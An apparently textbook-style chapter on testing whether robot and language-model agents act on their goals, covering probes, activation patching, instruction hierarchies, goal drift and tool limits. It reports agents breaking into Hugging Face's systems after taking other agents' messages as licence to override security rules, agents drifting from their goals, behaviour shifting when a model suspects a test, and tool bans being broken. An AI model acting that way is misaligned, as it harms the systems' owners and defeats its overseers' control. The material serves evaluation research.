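A goal input can change what an agent does only by changing something inside the agent's network. The network turns its input into an action through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers use three techniques to trace the goal through these activations. A linear probe tests whether the goal can be decoded from a layer's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that effect.

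### Decoding, estimating and replacing

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the goal from the activations h at one layer. It gives each possible goal g the score w_g·h + b_g, using weights learned from recorded runs, and predicts the goal with the highest score. If it predicts well on new runs, the layer contains information about the goal, but later layers may not use that information.

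Both kinds of patching compare two runs that differ only in the goal input. The clean run has the original goal, and the corrupted run has a different or damaged one. The experimenter chooses a number M that summarizes the output, such as the probability of going through the red door. In activation patching, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces the activation a at one place with its value from the clean run. The effect is

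M(a ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt).

This takes another run of the network for every place tested. Attribution patching is cheaper because it estimates the effect as

(a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂M/∂a,

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass cover the whole network. The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line as a changes.

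Suppose one layer of a policy for the two-door room has two units. The first, h₁, is 1 if the goal is red and −1 if it is blue, and the second, h₂, encodes the lamp's color in the same way. The clean goal is red, the corrupted goal is blue, and the lamp stays the same. The table shows the effect of patching h₁ in three such policies. As before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Policy | Probability of red door | Probe accuracy for goal | Attribution patching | Activation patching |
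|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-follower | σ(20h₂) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Hesitant reader | σ(h₁) | 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Decisive reader | σ(20h₁) | 100% | 0.00000008 | 1.00 |

The probe decodes the goal perfectly for all three policies because h₁ is a copy of the goal. In the lamp-follower, nothing after this layer uses h₁, so the goal has no effect on the action even though it can be decoded from h₁. Attribution patching estimates the goal's effect roughly correctly for the hesitant reader but misses it for the decisive reader, where the output has saturated and the gradient is close to zero.

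Activation patching can miss a goal signal too. If a network carries two copies of the goal, replacing one may not change the action because the other still determines it. Finding no effect at one location therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use its goal.

### Which changes of wording affect the action

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied both kinds of patching to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In each model, a language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a separate module, the action expert, generates the movements. The expert starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts how to change it into a good sequence of actions.

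They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in LIBERO's Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways. They defined M as the error in the expert's prediction, measured against the demonstrated actions, and patched the attention output in each layer of the expert.

| Corruption | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "put" becomes "place" | weak |
| More general word | "apple" becomes "fruit" | weak |
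| Reversed direction | "left" becomes "right" | the largest in early layers of both models |
| Absent object | the noun names something found in no LIBERO scene | weak, and in GR00T about the same as a synonym |
| Empty instruction | no text | strong, and the largest in GR00T's late layers |

The model can identify most tasks in the Long suite from the scene, so naming an absent object removes little information it needs and has a weak effect. The strong effect of corrupting direction words is harder to interpret because only some instructions contain them. The results for that condition therefore come from fewer tasks than the others. Corrupting the nouns in those same instructions would show whether the stronger effect comes from the type of word or the choice of tasks.

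The effects also appeared in different layers of the two models. In GR00T, they were concentrated in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers and followed a repeating pattern that matches the layers where the expert receives information from the backbone. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and past layer 12. Because the models differ in many ways, Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and network design as a hypothesis.

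Most of this map comes from attribution patching, which they checked against activation patching on a subset of layers. In GR00T the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. In π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09, so the estimates there are almost useless for predicting the true effects. The disagreement was worst for reversed directions, where attribution patching estimated an effect near zero or slightly positive in several layers while activation patching found a strongly negative one. By the formula above, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error, as we would expect if the correct instruction helps. Direction words therefore do affect π0.5, but mapping their effect layer by layer requires activation patching.

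Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each corruption changed the overall arrangement of the activations. In GR00T, reversing a direction word changed it very little, despite the large effect on the action. Looking only for big changes in the activations would therefore have missed the words that affected the action most.

The paper stresses that these results show where language influences the network but don't show that the network understands it correctly. The error measures how far each prediction is from the original demonstration, even when the corrupted instruction asks for something else. If "left" becomes "right", the error rises whether the robot correctly heads right or heads nowhere useful. Telling these cases apart would require demonstrations of the new task or full runs with the new instruction.

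### What probes find in robot policies

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes from probes that all five VLAs it studied encode their instructions. It reports that a probe on the late layers can identify the category of the prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But a network could pass this test without representing the goal, because telling an empty prompt from a correct one doesn't require knowing which object the correct one names.

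The detailed results include prompt or task probes for only three of the five models. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, the probe identified the task, which in LIBERO can often be inferred from the image. A probe for the goal in π0.5 peaked at 76.4% accuracy in the language backbone and 66.4% in the action expert, well below 99%.

The paper also concludes that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on vision when the scene reveals the task. The evidence is mainly behavioral, from the success rates with blank instructions described earlier. SmolVLA seems to be the exception, since it failed completely on the Object suite without its instruction.

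One of the paper's experiments resembles the lamp-follower example. At the last layer of π0.5's action expert, the researchers identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished four tasks. They then copied the values of those 20 dimensions from a run of one task into a run of another. In three of the five task pairs tested, the robot still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Copying all 1,024 values reduced success on the original task to zero in four of the five pairs.

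So a part of the network from which the goal can be decoded had little influence on which task the robot did. The network may still use those dimensions, and the other 1,004 may carry the goal too. Copying 15 dimensions associated with the movement itself also left success mostly intact, which suggests that replacing so few dimensions rarely changes anything.

### Injecting activations from another task

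The main experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaces much more of the network's state. The researchers recorded π0.5's activations during a successful run of one task (the source run). They ran a different task, with its own scene and instruction, and at every time step overwrote the activations in the last two of the expert's 18 layers with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm moved more like the source run than like a normal run of the instructed task. It completed the instructed task in 2.6% of episodes.

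The measure behind the 99.6% compares directions of movement. If a is the action after injection, a_source the action in the source run and a_told the action in a normal run of the instructed task, then

Δ = cos(a, a_source) − cos(a, a_told).

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers count a positive Δ as an override, but exclude values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. Excluding ties makes sense when both tasks require nearly the same movement, since Δ is then close to zero whichever task the arm is following. But it can also remove most of the evidence.

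| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so its 99.8% describes only the other 40%. Only 0.3% of π0.5's steps were ties, so its result covers nearly all of them. GR00T's rate was 57.0% by this measure but 6.7% when the researchers compared the gripper's velocity instead and included ties. Few of GR00T's steps were ties, so the switch to velocity explains most of the drop.

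An arm can also match the source's direction at most steps without following the same path. When the researchers compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 of π0.5's episodes, 87.0% were closer to the source. The share was about 90% in the Goal suite but 46% in Long, where they suspect that injection often cut the run short and distorted the comparison.

### Are the injected states too unnatural?

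Injection puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself, and a disturbed network might revert to any familiar movement. The researchers measured how far the injected activations were from natural ones, relative to how much natural ones vary. At the first of the two layers, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for natural ones. Only 0.4% of injected activations fell within the range containing 95% of natural ones.

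To test whether disturbance alone explains the override, the researchers replaced the recorded activations with random ones of the same overall size. The arm then moved more like the source in 50% of 50 episodes and 45.5% of a further 200, about what chance would produce. Success on the instructed task still fell, from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to 0% on Object. A random disturbance can therefore make the arm fail its task, but it doesn't reproduce the source's movements.

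Another control tests whether overwriting activations is harmful in itself. When the researchers injected activations from a run of the same task, π0.5's success fell by less than five points on three LIBERO suites and by 11 on Long. Overwriting therefore does little harm when the injected activations fit the scene. Neither control shows that the network processes a mismatched injection as it would a state it had computed itself.

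The override also grows with injection strength. The researchers blended the recorded activations with the network's own and ran 35 episodes at each strength.

| Share of recorded activation | Episodes that followed the source | Instructed task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

At 25%, the injection rarely redirected the arm but already caused many failures. An experimenter who recorded only whether the arm succeeded would have mistaken this damage for a change of goal.

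### What the override says about the goal

The paper interprets the override as evidence that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, which the policy replays regardless of the objects in view. But the injection covers every position from which the expert produces actions, and little computation remains after its last layer. It therefore overwrites whatever the network had computed about the new scene and instruction. Even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would repeat the recorded movements under this injection.

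Tests on a real robot arm support the same conclusion. When researchers injected activations from a block-stacking task while the arm had instructions to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. Injecting activations from the toy task during block-stacking redirected the arm in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, the arm never did the other task. The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its position during recording. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, but without it the arm went to the new one. So this policy can track a moved object, and the old position came from the recorded activations.

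Another experiment in the paper gives more information about the goal because it changes the language backbone, not the action expert. It starts from the meaningless filler instructions described earlier. The researchers computed the average difference between the backbone's activations with the true instruction and with the filler, then added that difference at the instruction's positions. GR00T here is version N1.5.

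| What the model received | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler plus the true instruction's difference | 75% | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler plus a random change of the same size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Filler plus another task's difference | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

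In four of the five models, this change restored much of the lost success. The random change didn't, so the content of the difference matters, not just its size. For π0.5, adding a single direction, the same at every position of the instruction, worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone. A pilot had found no effect at layers 9 and 13, which suggests that the network incorporates the instruction early. SmolVLA needed a separate difference for each position. In X-VLA, the instruction spreads into the image positions, so the change had to cover those too.

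This is good evidence that a goal signal in the backbone controls which task the robot does when no other instruction competes with it. The experiment doesn't test whether the signal could override a different instruction. The last row of the table gives only the success rate on the original task. Recording how often the robot did the other task would turn this control into a goal swap inside the network.

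### Where task differences fade

The backbone can carry a goal that the action expert barely responds to. *DERAIL* looked for the point in π0.5 where the goal signal weakens. The experimenters gave the model four instructions in turn, keeping the image, the robot's position and the starting noise fixed. At each stage of the network, they measured the average distance between the activations for each pair of instructions, divided by the typical size of the activations. This ratio is 0 if the instruction makes no difference and about 1.41 if the activations are equally large and point in unrelated directions.

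In a run toward a wine bottle, the four instructions produced clearly different movements at step 10, when the gripper was still approaching, but much more similar movements at step 25, when it was close to the bottle.

| Stage | Step 10 | Step 25 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, words for the object | 0.782 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Backbone, final text token | 0.551 | 0.497 | 90% |
| Action expert, first update | 0.250 | 0.039 | 16% |
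| Action expert, last update | 0.737 | 0.141 | 19% |

The first row is weak evidence because the words for the objects differ between instructions and so start with different activations. The final token is more informative because it is the same line break under all four instructions, and any difference there must come from the rest of the text. Since 90% of that difference remained at step 25, the backbone was still distinguishing the tasks when the action expert had nearly stopped doing so.

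This fits the earlier finding that π0.5 often failed to change course once it was close to an object. It also helps explain why amplifying the small remaining differences between its predicted actions improved switching. A second run showed the same pattern, but the experimenters traced only eight states in all.

The measure gives the distance between activations but not their effect on the action. A small difference can change the action, as with the direction words in GR00T, and a large one can have no effect, as with the lamp-follower's copy of its goal. Activation patching could test the explanation directly. The experimenter would copy the backbone's activations from a run with one instruction into a run with another, first at step 25, when the gripper is close to the bottle, and then at step 10. If the copy changed the action at step 10 but not at step 25, the expert would be receiving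 the goal at step 25 without acting on it.

### An agent without a goal input

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to change the goals of an agent that has no goal input. The agent is a small network of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, and earns rewards for achievements such as crafting tools. Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's internal search inspired the project.

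Probes predicted what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather, equally well from its activations and from the raw observation, because the scene and the agent's inventory often make the next step obvious. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't represent these goals in a form that a linear probe can find. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The task probes on VLAs also need to be compared with probes on the raw observation.

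Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. They interpret this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and they found no general mechanism that could accept an arbitrary goal. Each transplant required first training a copy on the new reward, whereas a working goal input lets an operator change the goal without training.

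## Testing language-model agents whose goals are given as text

A language-model agent receives its goal as text, in a single sequence called the context. The context also contains search results, messages from other people and a record of what the agent has already done. Any of this text can contain instructions, so the agent has to work out which ones set its goal. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where agents got this wrong. During a test, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their own instructions.

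Developers label each piece of text with its source. The system message comes from whoever runs the agent, user messages come from the person using it, and tool outputs include things like web pages. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out OpenAI's version, which ranks the system message first, then the application developer, the user and tool outputs. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, then

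Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Models learn in training to follow a user's requests unless they conflict with the system message. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user's request for the PIN but follow a request to answer in French. Models can fail to apply this rule, so experimenters have to test whether they follow it.

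### Deciding which words are the goal

Before swapping a goal, the experimenter has to find all the text that expresses it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a trading simulation in which the agent manages a hedge fund's stocks. Its goal is either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks that grow fastest are all emitters, so no stock serves both goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use two versions of the system message for this simulation, which differ in four sentences:

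| Sentence | Profit version | Emissions version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | maximize the fund's profits | minimize emissions from the portfolio |
| Reminder | profit is the only goal | low emissions are the only goal |
| Budget | spend all of it on profit and ignore emissions | spend all of it on low emissions and ignore profit |
| Choice of stocks | move all funds, including past investments, to the highest-growth stocks | move all funds, including past investments, to the lowest-emission stocks |

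Swapping only the first sentence would leave three that still direct the agent toward the old goal, so the experiment would test how the agent handles a contradictory prompt.

The text shared by both versions can also favor one goal. It says that the agent works at a hedge fund and should decide purely on its analysts' information, which consists of growth forecasts. Without the four goal sentences, the agent would probably still buy high-growth stocks. A run with the profit goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal sentences affect the agent's choices, just as a run in a LIBERO scene that reveals the task is weak evidence that the instruction affects the robot's behavior.

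Suppose that the agent can buy either an oil stock with a high growth forecast or a solar stock with low emissions. The earlier tests then become:

| Test | Goal in system message | Goal in user message | Faithful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, first run | profit | none | oil |
| Swap, second run | emissions | none | solar |
| Removal | none | none | none, but shows the default |
| Conflict, first run | profit | emissions | oil |
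| Conflict, second run | emissions | profit | solar |
| Same-channel control | none | both, in each order | none, but shows preferences |

Both conflict runs are necessary because an agent that always buys solar stocks would look obedient in one and disobedient in the other. The control, in which both instructions have the same source, shows whether the agent prefers one goal or whichever instruction comes first. Each condition also needs repeated runs because the model samples its words at random, even though the simulation's random seed fixes the stocks and messages.

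Conflicts between instructions are easier to score when a program can compute the output each instruction calls for. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the system message asks the model to put XML tags around the user message, while the user message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Exchanging the two instructions reverses which output is correct. A response that matches neither output counts as "other".

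Chen and colleagues distinguish goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how. They found no conflicts between two goals in the hierarchy training sets they examined from OpenAI and Nvidia. Training on 9,544 conflicts between goals improved two models on four other benchmarks. Their measure, performance with a conflict divided by performance without one, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. This ratio adjusts for basic competence, but it exceeded 100% in a few cases where a model did better with a conflict than without.

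### Conflicts between system and user

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicting constraints, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of constraints and tested each pair twice, swapping which constraint came from the system and which from the user. When given only one constraint, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. In conflicts, they followed the system's constraint and not the user's 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model.

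To separate priority from general failure, Geng and colleagues use a ratio with the same form as the reliance index, leaving out responses that satisfy neither constraint. A high ratio can therefore hide frequent failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o explicitly mentioned the conflict in 12% of responses. Of those, 47.9% followed only the system's constraint, 0.7% followed only the user's and 51.4% followed neither. The ratio for those responses is 0.99.

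A model might also follow the system message because it comes first, not because of its label. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, test this by putting both constraints in the user message. They calculate

effect of the system label = P(system constraint wins) − P(same constraint wins when it comes first in the user message).

Across 41 pairs of constraints and eight models, this effect ranged from +0.45 for Google's Gemma-4-31B to −0.29 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was *less* likely to follow a constraint when it was moved into the system message. The effect was only +0.02 for Gemma-3-27B, perhaps because its prompt format has no system role and merges the system text into the user's message. All eight models followed each constraint at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it, so an inability to follow the constraints doesn't explain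 these differences.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. The probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for a classifier that received only the type of constraint, its direction and the style of wording. But on four of the conflicts, adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes to the activations raised the rate of following the system instruction from 13% to only 16%. Adding an average of four separate probe directions raised it to 53%. As in the robot policies, how well a signal could be decoded was a poor predictor of how much it controlled behavior.

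Newer models handle conflicting instructions better on average, though with large gaps. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*, a study for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. The tests included conflicts between the system message and the user, and between the user and instructions hidden in tool outputs.

| Average success | System over user | User over tool output |
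|---|---|---|
| Without a conflict | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| With a conflict | 84.6% | 69.6% |

A model that handles one kind of conflict well may handle the other less well. Grok 4.20 followed the system message in 92.7% of conflicts with the user, but followed the user's instructions in only 61.2% of conflicts with tool outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%, respectively. These results can't be compared directly with those of Geng and colleagues because the conflicts and scoring rules differ.

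A model can also improve its hierarchy score by refusing more requests. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the system message says isn't confidential. GPT-5-Mini handled 79% of these requests correctly before training on their dataset and 100% afterward. Its score on a separate test of system–user conflicts rose from 84% to 95%, so more frequent refusal is unlikely to explain that gain. Its score on system–developer conflicts stayed at 86%.

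### Goal drift over a long task

An agent may follow its goal in the first few steps and gradually abandon it. Arike and colleagues call this *goal drift* and measure it by comparing a run under pressure with a baseline run under the same goal. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its goal, the drift score is

max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure).

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Because the formula turns negative differences into zeros before averaging, random variation alone can look like drift. If the difference is +0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the average score is 0.05.

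The pressure came from news articles and emails, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns. None of them directly told the agent to change its goal. With a system message that only stated the goal, four 2024 models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was their only goal greatly reduced drift. Experimenters comparing models therefore have to state the goal equally firmly in each prompt.

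Arike and colleagues also tested goal switching by telling agents in advance to pursue one goal until the fund reached a target, then switch to the other. The agents had to notice for themselves when the fund reached it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to buy the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Most agents did worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones, so scoring only purchases would have understated the drift.

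To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the system message doesn't seem to be the main cause. They then kept the user messages but replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, and drift increased as they replaced more responses. They see this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own history. But an agent that copied random strings couldn't use its trading tools, and the score counts unspent money as drift, so the test can't distinguish an agent that has lost its goal from one that has stopped working.

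Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave these models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for 10 steps. Several of them drifted too. In another test, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system message to ask for low emissions. A final test put the profit goal in the system message and the emissions goal in a user message, with no other pressure.

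| Model | Continuing a drifted run | Adopts the edited goal | Follows system over user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovers | yes | always |
| Qwen3-235B | drifts | no | often |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | drifts | yes | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | some drift | no | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | finds the goal but struggles to pursue it | yes | more often than without reasoning |

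Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT models at following the system over the user, but it adopted the drift and did not follow the edited goal. Menon and colleagues conclude that obeying the hierarchy poorly predicts resistance to drift. The table supports this for these tests, which ran the conflict in only one direction. Gemini chose low emissions whether that goal came from the edited system message or the user, so its apparent preference for the user could partly be a preference for low emissions. Such a preference can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's results, because without reasoning it followed the user's request for low emissions but not the same goal in the edited system message.

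The continuation test also used a single drifted run, so its ten repetitions per model are weak evidence of how the models would respond to other histories. It doesn't separate the influence of the written record from that of the portfolio the agent takes over, either. As with the robots, it would help to start a fresh run from the same position, giving the agent the same stocks without the record of how it came to own them.

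Some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini struggled to pursue its goal fully when an earlier version of the system message didn't say that the agent should also reinvest money already in stocks. After a sentence saying so was added, it pursued the goal fully and consistently.

The researchers also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages pressed it to prioritize the sickest. In this simulation, most models recovered well when given a history in which the agent had drifted from its goal. The drift score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes, from 0 to 1. If insurance is unrelated to how sick patients are, an agent that sorted them purely by severity would score about 0.5, as would one that ordered them at random. A score near 0.5 could therefore mean that the agent had switched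 completely to the other goal or was following neither.

### When the agent recognizes a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Menon and colleagues noticed it in some of their transcripts. They suggest an agent that suspects it is being tested might follow the user's latest instruction to show flexibility.

An agent's score can change with how often it recognizes that it is being tested, even if its ordinary behavior stays the same. Suppose an agent follows its goal in every run it recognizes as a test and in 60% of all other runs. If it recognizes 2% of test runs, it scores about 61%, and if it recognizes 20%, it scores 68%. Randomly assigning goals still shows that the goal affected behavior in the test, but not that the effect would be as large in real use.

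Comparisons between conditions can also be confounded, because a blunt contradiction between two messages probably looks more like a test than an ordinary request does. The experimenter can make the conflict more natural and compare runs where the agent mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, though an agent may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### What agents say about their goals

Asking an agent for its goal is much easier than running a swap, but the answer isn't evidence that the goal guides its actions. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and identified two low-emission stocks as poor performers that it should consider selling. It then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. The agent could name the goal by reading it in the system message, even if the goal had no effect on its trades.

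The goals that agents report can still correlate with their behavior. Arike and colleagues asked agents for their goal at the end of each run and had another language model classify the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. But an agent could have inferred its answer from the trades in its context, in which case its actions would explain its answer.

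A stronger test would change the statement. These agents reason in writing before each trade, so the experimenter could replace "my goal is profit" with "my goal is low emissions" in that reasoning and let the agent continue. If its trades changed, that would show that the written statement has some influence on them. If they didn't, the original statement could still accurately describe the agent's goal without affecting its trades.

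### Limits on how an agent pursues its goal

A prompt often includes limits as well as a goal, such as which files or tools the agent may use. These limits need their own tests, because an agent could pass every goal-swap test and still break the limits whenever they made the goal harder to reach. The experimenter should keep the goal fixed, add or remove the limit, and choose a task where breaking the limit would help the agent reach the goal.

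McCauley and colleagues tested several limits on tool use in the system message, with users making requests that would break those limits. On average, models obeyed a ban on one tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. They obeyed limits on how to use a permitted tool in 91.5% of cases. Across the benchmark's system–user conflicts, adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on matched cases.

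A refusal can count as obeying a ban, so readers need to consider these scores alongside the model's success on permitted tasks. A high average may also be inadequate for a long-running agent. If it respects a limit 99% of the time, it has only about a 37% chance of respecting it across 100 independent opportunities to break it.
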